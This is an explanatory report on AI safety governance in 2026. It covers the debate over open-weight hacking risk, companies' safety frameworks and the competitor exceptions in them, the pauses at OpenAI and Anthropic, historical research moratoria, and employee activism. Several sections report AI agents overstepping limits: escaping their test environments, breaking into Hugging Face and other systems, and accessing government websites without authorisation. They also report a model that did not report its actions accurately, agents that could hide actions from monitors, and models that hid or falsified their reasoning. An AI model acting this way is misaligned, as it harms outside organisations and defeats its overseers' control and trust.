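Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter about open models, argued a few weeks before Black October that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model in April. He expected more security incidents, but thought existing trouble would accelerate rather than a new kind of danger emerge. His main evidence was GLM-5.3, a model of similar ability published by Z.ai. More than a month after its release, he saw little public sign that much had changed.

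He contrasted this with what others had predicted in April. The podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz expected "chaos", because attackers would learn of unknown flaws in nearly all software. Anthropic wrote that the consequences "could be severe" if such capabilities spread. In August Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned that open-weight models with strong hacking skills would probably speed up the threat significantly. Unlike Wiblin and Mowshowitz, Anthropic and OpenAI have products to protect from open-weight competitors.

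On 30 October, Lambert (2026) returned to his claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely stood by it but said he was nervous, and noted that he was not a security expert. He conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for a period of expensive and difficult repairs, and that some people in AI safety had described the danger reasonably. He still distinguished between technology companies having to work much harder, which he had seen, and public infrastructure failing, which he had not yet seen.

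Lambert is right that predictions of disaster should be possible to disprove, and the strongest of them had not come true by the end of October. He also makes a good practical point about the Firefox experiments, which is that an exploit is one step in a crime, and the attacker still has to lure victims to the page and profit from what the exploit collects.

But his comparison has a weakness. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 after Glasswing's members had spent nearly five months finding and repairing flaws, whereas a public release of Mythos in April would have reached attackers before any of that work. If the repairs are why GLM-5.3 did little damage, the quiet weeks in September are evidence that the delay succeeded and little evidence of what would have happened without it. Lambert's conclusion is much stronger if the repairs made no difference.

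A quiet month is also limited evidence about GLM-5.3 itself. Suppose someone gave even odds that the model would cause severe harm. If such harm had a 30% chance of becoming visible within five weeks, five quiet weeks should lower their estimate only from 50% to about 41%. If that chance were 80%, their estimate should fall to about 17%. The 30% figure seems closer to the truth, because criminals need time to adopt new tools and companies often discover break-ins months later.

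Supporters of open weights add that GLM-5.3 also helps people defend against attacks. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. A researcher at the safety organisation SaferAI called this overstated, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Delangue's argument works best for organisations with enough staff to act on what the model finds.

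Researchers could test the effect of the five months more directly by running GLM-5.3, with equal budgets, against important programs as they were on 7 April and against the versions in use when Z.ai published the weights. If it broke into many of the April versions and few of the August ones, the head start had prevented attacks that an open-weight Mythos would have made possible. If it did equally well against both, defenders had found thousands of flaws without making the software much harder to attack.

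## Company promises to pause and the exceptions in them

Anthropic and Z.ai decided case by case how long to hold back Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. Several developers have also published policies that set out in advance when they would stop training or releasing a model. These safety frameworks are voluntary, and each company writes, interprets and amends its own. Anthropic and OpenAI have added clauses that let them take fewer precautions if a competitor does.

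### How a safety framework works

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists twelve companies with such policies, including Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. In a typical policy, the company names an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. It then describes how it will test for that ability, lists the safeguards that a model with the ability would need, and promises to act if those safeguards aren't ready.

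Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels in the first version of its framework. A model reached level 3 if access to it would substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that tested whether it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic promised to secure such a model's weights against theft before training it further. It also promised to deploy the model only if experts had tried and failed to get dangerous help from it.

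The tests had to give a warning before a model became dangerous. Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods. It aimed to set the tests to give a warning at about a sixth of the dangerous level. If a model fell just short of the warning at one test, its effective compute could grow fourfold by the next, to about two thirds of the dangerous level, and Anthropic would still have time to stop.

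The sixfold margin works only if the company can tell how far a model is from the dangerous level. In its public log of changes to the framework, Anthropic (2026) reviews the first year and reports that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this margin, and that its methods could not predict such a margin with confidence. It had also finished one round of tests three days late. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and in October 2024 it replaced the fixed margin with more general requirements.

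Passing a warning threshold does not necessarily stop a release. Google reported in 2025 that its Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview model had passed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks, and said it was speeding up work on safeguards. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) cite this case in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* and object that AI companies both set the thresholds and judge whether they have reached them. Governments don't let drug or food manufacturers alone decide whether their products are safe.

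### Anthropic's pledge of 2023

Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training or delay deployment whenever its models' abilities outran its safeguards. If a test showed warning signs and the safeguards were not in place, the company would stop training and investigate. If the model had already passed the dangerous level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. It also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, Anthropic called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy, which it was adopting unilaterally.

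In the original text, Anthropic said it would not count other companies' language models as part of the existing risk when measuring how much risk its own model added. It explained that counting them could start a race to the bottom, and that a rival's dangerous model would not make a dangerous model of its own acceptable.

Anthropic's pledge to pause had two exceptions. In an extreme emergency, for instance if a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe by developing AI recklessly, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions after consulting governments. The board could also change the policy, as long as the company published the change before acting on it. The second exception was much broader because it allowed the board to remove the pledge itself.

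The pledge stayed much the same until early 2026. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

### The replacement of February 2026

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that the company cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone. It promises to delay a model only in certain situations, which depend on its competitors:

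| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a similar model has contained the risk | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
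| A competitor is close and has weak safeguards, or the evidence is unclear | No delay |

The last row follows from what Anthropic left out. It is also the situation in which people worry most about a race.

These promises apply only to what Anthropic calls highly capable models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress. For less capable models, the company plans to keep its existing safeguards, such as filters that block help with biological weapons, whatever its competitors do.

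Even the promise in the first row may lapse before the safeguards are ready. Suppose Anthropic has a four-month lead and needs seven months to build adequate safeguards. If it pauses and its rivals don't, it loses its lead after four months and may then resume without the safeguards. The promise is more useful when the lead is larger, because the pause can last longer.

#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main reason is that if it paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. The company acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

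Anthropic (2026) also reviewed what the old policy had achieved. Its staff had built better filters because they needed to meet level 3, and they had put the level 3 safeguards in place in May 2025 at reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version.

Anthropic had also expected that a model's crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but the tests rarely gave a clear answer. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but this didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and developers release stronger models before such trials are complete. Governments had meanwhile put competitiveness first. Some of the safeguards Anthropic had in mind for later levels might also be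 impossible for one company to implement alone. The research organisation RAND has concluded that nobody can yet protect model weights against the most capable states, and that doing so will probably require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it considered this contrary to the spirit of the policy. Changing the policy openly is better than that, because outsiders can at least see what the company no longer promises.

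#### The critics' replies

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post by an Anthropic employee who took significant responsibility for the change, partly concedes the critics' main complaint. It points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. But people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause even if competitors did not, and the post holds the company responsible for that impression. A commenter on the post thought it would be strange if an earlier promise to delay "if needed" had meant "unless others are not also delaying".

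Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, blames the companies for the race they now cite. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, he argues that they spent years obstructing regulation and could have avoided much of the competitive pressure by pushing to make their voluntary promises law. He calls Anthropic the most striking case because it had talked the most about safety.

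An unconditional promise to pause can change what rivals do, as in the model of one careful team, though Anthropic is right that a lone pause may achieve little. A conditional promise can have a similar effect if rivals make the same promise and each company can check on the others. Williams and Freund compare the two versions of Anthropic's commitment in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, and describe the old one as a pause whenever Anthropic couldn't put the required protections in place in time. Outsiders could judge whether Anthropic had kept that promise from facts about Anthropic alone, but to judge the new one they also need to know how close its competitors are and how well those competitors protect their models.

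In April 2026 Anthropic added a sentence to its policy clarifying that it can still pause when the policy doesn't require it. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a "High" and a "Critical" capability threshold for hacking, for biological and chemical weapons, and for AI that improves itself. High capability requires safeguards before release. Critical capability also requires them during development, and OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified what safeguards would be good enough. A model is Critical for hacking if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

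The exception allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

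OpenAI argues that once criminals can use a rival's unprotected model, strict limits on a similar model protect fewer people. That is sound for a single decision, but several companies may use the same reasoning. If five companies each added 2% to the overall risk and called the increase too small to matter, together they would raise it by about 10%. The promise to stay safer than the worst rival doesn't prevent this, because a company can be slightly safer than a reckless competitor and still be unsafe.

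Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an independent commentary, points to another weakness, that OpenAI had not specified its safeguards for Critical models. An internal group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's chief executive or someone he appoints makes the final decision and can make it without the group. The board can reverse that decision.

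OpenAI's clause is harder to use unnoticed than the exception in Anthropic's version 3.0. OpenAI has to identify a rival's behaviour and announce its own change, whereas Anthropic's promise to delay lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. But OpenAI's clause can apply to safeguards on models well below the level at which Anthropic's promises about competitors begin.

### Google DeepMind's condition

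Google DeepMind ties its promises to Critical Capability Levels, its equivalent of the other companies' thresholds. In version 2.0 of its framework, published in February 2025, it stated that some protections would do little for society unless the whole industry adopted them, and that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. This condition is looser than OpenAI's because Google DeepMind listed no steps it had to take before relying on it.

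Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), released on 17 April 2026, added a lower set of "tracked" levels in certain areas. Google DeepMind (2025) says it already applies some protections before a model reaches a critical level. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the new version an improvement because of the added levels and a stricter security standard. But it finds the new governance section thin and notes that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

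### How well companies keep voluntary promises

In 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release and protecting unreleased weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a detailed rubric to score 16 companies' public disclosures against the eight commitments. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. For the security of weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

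A company with excellent security that disclosed nothing about it would also score zero, so the low figure partly reflects secrecy. Some secrecy about security is sensible, but competitors have little reason to hold back in return for a promise that nobody outside the company can check.

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks and define which risks would be intolerable. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of the resulting frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would score 52%.

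This second study graded companies' written policies, whereas Wang and colleagues looked for evidence of what companies had done. A company could write an excellent framework and ignore it, or behave more cautiously than its framework requires. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in 2026.

### OpenAI's pause in August

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI immediately stopped running its leading models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided for each kind of work whether it could safely resume.

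On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. This was a second reason for caution, and it was close to the situation in which OpenAI had promised to halt development.

On 18 August, OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it strengthened and tested its research systems. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Some training and testing of Astra continued under stricter security, but a significant number of other Astra projects remained paused.

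Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how one reads the framework. OpenAI did not stop all work on Astra, but it could argue that the stricter security it had introduced was the missing standard, so work that met it could continue. However, OpenAI wrote the standard, applied it to itself and judged the result within eleven days. The company was by then also rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

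OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no monetary figure. It estimated that its new monitoring system, which inspects what models do and alerts staff to suspicious behaviour, uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. With a fixed number of chips, a job that used to take 60 days would take 72. Over a few months, this could delay the affected work about as much as the two-week pause did.

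OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and released Astra, under the name GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

Anthropic slowed part of its work that same summer, after its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. It reported on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and had paused, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement-learning environments (simulated settings in which models practise tasks). This was narrower than a pause in all training, because a company can keep training on safer tasks while it repairs the riskier environments.

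### The second pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It also disclosed that some of its agents had gone beyond their instructions, for example by accessing government websites without authorisation. OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Associated Press, 2026).

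The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause covered reinforcement learning and internal use of the company's leading models. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own systems, and used them to escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI found no easy route that would also have hidden the agents from its monitors. It made repairs and resumed training on 1 October.

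The search also helped people outside OpenAI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Brotli's developers have since released fixed versions.

During the September pause, OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model didn't reliably stay within what users had authorised and didn't report well enough on what it had done. It was less "lazy" than earlier models, meaning it kept going when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off between these qualities, since a more persistent model may also continue past the limits users have set.

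The commercial cost of the decision is hard to judge. OpenAI lost the income and attention that a new model brings, but it had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier, so its customers still had a recent model. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra would have been harder if a competitor had just overtaken GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI's two pauses in training lasted about 25 days in total. Recent estimates put Chinese models four to eight months behind American ones, so even a delay of that length to OpenAI's next models would have been short compared with the American lead. The pauses were useful mainly because staff used them to find and fix specific faults. They are weaker evidence that the company would stop for a year over a problem nobody knew how to solve.

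### Why companies ask for joint limits

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, raised that harder problem in his 6 September essay "An Alien Mind". He wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep growing responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Alignment means making AI systems behave as people intend. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, company leaders increasingly think they can't safely slow down alone, and want governments, competitors and outside bodies to help impose limits on everyone.

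Six days later Dario Amodei made a more detailed proposal in "We Must Pace the Frontier". He called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Neither company could take the other two steps alone, and competition law may restrict the second. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had argued in early 2025 that safety would require everybody to work together.

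Conditional promises could be more useful if independent evaluators worked inside each company with similar access. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy requires the company to match its competitors' precautions if it has strong evidence that all of them have contained the risk. Press releases can hardly provide that evidence, but the evaluators could.

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Like the 2023 commitments, the accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. The low scores on weight security suggest that the auditors will matter only if they can publish what they find.

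Some people doubt that the companies want limits that would bind them. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, wrote on X that technology companies have long called for one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals in several states to require outside audits. A company could sincerely want one national rule and oppose differing state laws, but its response to an actual proposal is better evidence of what it wants than an essay.

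### The case against slowing down

Others reject a slowdown. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, told CBS News that warnings of human extinction were "doomsday narratives". David Sacks agreed that some caution was reasonable but thought the companies should manage the risks themselves and the warnings were turning into a panic. Trump has called the idea that AI could endanger humanity a hoax. Nvidia would sell fewer chips in a slowdown, though Amodei and Altman also have commercial interests in how governments regulate their competitors.

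Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a more specific reason. "We can't pause", he said, because China wouldn't, and if China pulled ahead in AI nothing else would matter. This is a serious objection to a long pause by American companies alone. It is much weaker against a two-week pause by a country that is months ahead, or against Amodei's third step, which would include other countries. It also doesn't count against repairing a system that agents can escape, since a country gains little from models it can't control.

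The critics are right that a slowdown has drawbacks even if rivals join it, so its advocates need to explain what the companies would do with the time, as OpenAI could for its eleven days in September.

### Harm from models that stay inside the company

A company can still use a model it withholds from the public, and the model can do harm from inside the company. Anthropic's 2023 framework distinguished the risks of deploying a powerful model from the risks of merely possessing one, since thieves might steal it or it might escape during internal use. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

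OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times. Organisations didn't need to be customers to be affected, and delaying a launch would not have protected them.

GPT-6.1 Astra is an especially clear example of the limits of withholding a model. A model that exceeds its authority endangers both the people who give it access to tools and outsiders whose systems it can reach. OpenAI protected its customers by not releasing the model, but only restrictions on internal use can protect outsiders from what it does at OpenAI.

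Those restrictions depend on the company's own monitoring, which had gaps. Before the summer, OpenAI's monitoring focused on internal use of its leading models and on their main reinforcement-learning runs, and it didn't cover every training run or test in which a model used tools. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

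Internal use can also make later models more dangerous. Anthropic's version 3.0 describes how a model that does much of a company's research could sabotage the training of its successors, or distort the evidence staff use to judge whether they are safe. Even a well-behaved model speeds up the company's work, so a developer that uses its best model only internally may appear to hold back while it advances faster than before.

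A pause in internal use deals with these dangers more directly than a delayed release. OpenAI's September pause stopped internal use for eleven days, but it also halted research that staff did with the models. Anthropic takes a less disruptive approach by including some unreleased models in the risk reports it publishes every three to six months. It must include any model it uses for large-scale research without human direction. The reports let outsiders examine the company's reasoning, but a model may have been in use for months before they read about it.

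## What researchers and employees can stop

The people who train and test a model usually learn of its dangers before anyone outside the company. They can decline to publish their methods, refuse to join a company, resign, warn the public or act together with colleagues, but they seldom decide whether a model is released. At OpenAI, for example, the chief executive and the board make the final decision. Scientists in other fields have sometimes been able to decide for themselves whether to hold back. Biologists managed to do so together in 1974, but nuclear physicists did not in 1939.

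### Why the recombinant-DNA moratorium held

The 1974 pause in recombinant-DNA research began with a letter by the biochemist Paul Berg and a few colleagues, which *Science* published on 26 July. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, they asked scientists to put off two types of experiment: giving bacteria resistance genes that their species did not already have, and linking genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

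The field was still small, and its leaders knew one another. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes an evening in Sicily in 1971 when Berg and about eighty others at a summer school discussed the possible hazards over beer until midnight. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the main method for such experiments, signed the 1974 letter, so the people asking for the pause were among those it would restrict.

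A biologist who broke the moratorium would have gained little, because biologists build careers by publishing, and a published result would have exposed the violation. The Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty between states, came into effect a month after the Asilomar conference (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). It had no such protection against secret violations, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a large weapons programme for years after joining it.

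At Asilomar, about 150 scientists graded experiments by risk. They kept some off-limits and allowed others with suitable containment, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the American research, turned this approach into rules for the laboratories it funded. A laboratory that ignored the rules could lose its grant.

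A common funder can make a large difference even when most scientists are already willing to cooperate. Suppose ten laboratories decide independently whether to observe a moratorium. If the fear of losing a grant raises each laboratory's chance of observing it from 90% to 99%, the chance that all ten do rises from about 35% to about 90%.

Berg's group also asked for fairly little, since the conference came only seven months after the letter and no company had a finished product to delay. Boyer co-founded Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies, in 1976. The American rules did not bind private companies, although many chose to follow them. The moratorium is therefore better evidence of what researchers can do before an industry exists than of what employees can do at a company.

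### Nuclear fission in 1939

German chemists reported in January 1939 that neutrons could split uranium atoms. If each split released enough new neutrons to split more atoms, the resulting chain reaction might make a bomb possible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, asked colleagues not to publish measurements of these neutrons because he feared Nazi Germany would use the results. Enrico Fermi and others in the United States agreed to hold back their papers, and some British physicists supported the plan.

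In Paris, Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group had already published its finding that fission releases neutrons. When the Americans asked him to withhold further results, he replied that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, since the American press had reported similar work. The Americans published their papers in April, and the Paris group followed with an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission. Within days, two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German army about uranium as an explosive.

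One group was enough to end the plan, as the unilateralist's curse would predict. Joliot-Curie disagreed with Szilard about whether secrecy could still work. He did not want to help Germany, and he later joined the French Resistance.

Secrecy held from 1940, when the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send sensitive papers to a committee before printing them. Authors could publish their papers after the war with the original dates, so they lost less credit by waiting. Unlike Szilard, editors could also stop an author who disagreed. Later the US government took over the research and enforced secrecy itself.

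The delay may have kept a useful result from Germany. Fermi and Szilard found that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists tested less pure graphite, concluded that it would not, and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this slowed the German program. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Americans had stopped publishing on fission, and he wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb.

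### The pause letter of March 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to spend the time writing shared safety rules with independent experts. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not pause quickly. The letter had over 1,100 signatures when Fortune (2023) reported on it a week later, and has since reached 31,810.

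No leading developer announced a pause. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would not commit to one (Mollman, 2023). In May Google launched PaLM 2 and announced that its next model, Gemini, was already in training (Google, 2023). Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. In September Amazon promised to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, one of several deals and launches that led Gizmodo (2023) to compare the supposed pause to a starting gun.

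OpenAI, however, may have met the letter's main demand without pausing anything. Sam Altman said in April that the company was not training GPT-5, and in May he told the Senate that it had no plans to do so within six months, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023). OpenAI was instead connecting GPT-4 to the internet and to other software, which the letter did not cover.

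Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He had an obvious interest in objecting, but he was partly right. Berg's group had named particular experiments that a biologist could recognise in advance, whereas before training a model, an AI developer can only estimate whether it will be more powerful than GPT-4.

The two groups of signatories also had different powers. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak had no large model to stop training, and the heads of the leading AI companies had not signed. More signatures would probably not have helped. The Future of Life Institute later called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. The companies have not stopped development, although more than 134,000 people have signed.

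Many AI company leaders signed a statement that the non-profit Center for AI Safety published in May 2023. The one-sentence statement called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman could sign it without changing OpenAI's plans because it didn't specify any action. The statement didn't restrain the companies, but it made the fear of extinction harder to dismiss as something only outsiders believed.

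### "Pacing the Frontier"

Employees of AI companies made a more specific request on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, 1,134 of them signed "Pacing the Frontier" that day, including Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Almost a quarter of the signatories (267) are anonymous in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list saved that evening.

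AI workers at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, explaining that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that experts think the companies want neutral, government-backed guidance, with a way to verify a slowdown and rules that bind everyone at once.

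The signatories avoided a weakness of the 2023 letter by addressing a government, which can bind companies that would rather not cooperate. But they put off the harder question of when to use the tools, on which they disagree. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes Danny Sawyer of Google, who thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good. He signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would prefer that the companies design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in.

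*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz, defends the letter's cautious wording as the way to get so many senior people to sign. It also reproduces a harsher review by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares objects that engineers who feared a bridge would collapse would not begin a joint statement by praising the better commutes it could bring. The cautious wording probably did win signatures, but it also means the list doesn't show how many employees would support an actual slowdown.

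The commentary also estimates that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's had signed by the first evening, based on employee numbers from LinkedIn. These figures are rough, and employees who didn't sign may not have heard of the letter in time.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The letter therefore doesn't show what employees could achieve against their employer's wishes.

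### When employees threaten to leave

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, in which the company helped the US military analyse drone footage, and some resigned. In response, Google decided not to renew the contract. The Pentagon continued the project with other companies, including Palantir, so the protest did not keep the technology from the military.

OpenAI's staff used even more power in November 2023, after the board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft unless the board resigned, and he was back within five days. The threat worked because nearly everyone joined it and a rival was ready to hire them. Altman's removal also endangered a planned sale of shares held by many employees. Employees who wanted to stop a profitable release would have to act against that same financial interest.

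Researchers and employees may also be losing power, because a company that can do more of its research with AI loses less when its researchers leave. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its own software.

### What a resignation changes

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, announced in May 2023 that he had left Google. He said he wanted to speak about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on the company, which he thought had behaved responsibly. Google presented PaLM 2 nine days later. Hinton's departure did little harm to Google's research, since other people had long known his main methods. But it gave his warnings more weight, because a famous scientist who criticises his own field and has no product to sell is hard to dismiss as a competitor or a crank.

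Jacob Coxon, who was 27, had no such reputation. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training a model. When he left Anthropic on 8 September 2026, he wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that 100 million people saw his posts. According to Outlook Business' *AI Firms Gambling With Our Lives*, he thought many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic understood it but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly.

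Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months. Employees must stay for six before any of their shares vest, so he gave up money by leaving. But he also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. His resignation is therefore good evidence that he was sincere and expected the pressure to get worse, but not evidence of a particular safety lapse.

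Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with much of what Coxon wrote. Axios reported that he put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, but he believed Anthropic was trying its best, and he stayed. Coxon can speak freely, but he can no longer see what Anthropic is training or argue against it in a meeting. Hubinger still can, although staying means lending his reputation to a company that may overrule him.

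If the most worried employees leave a company, its staff may become less cautious as a group. Suppose that four of the ten people reviewing a model would advise against its release. If three of them resign in protest and the company replaces them with people who approve of the release, the share of objectors falls from 40% to 10%. People who refuse to join a company because of the risks of its models have a similar effect on its staff.

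Researchers who leave may also start a competitor. Former OpenAI employees, several of them worried about safety, founded Anthropic in 2021. Whatever good the company has done for safety research, it also became another leading developer competing to build AI.

Some employees cannot speak freely even after leaving. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a letter protesting that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone but the companies. The Hill reported that they wanted companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and that six of them signed anonymously. Shortly before the letter, OpenAI had dropped exit terms under which departing staff could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. It did so after press reports about the terms.

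### The disputes of November 2026

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published on 24 November, Mills (2026) described disputes inside the two companies, citing more than two dozen unnamed people. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. In tests, the models had been difficult and perhaps impossible to control. Some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

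According to these sources, some people at the companies thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted to keep future models for internal use only or stop training new ones. Several employees feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

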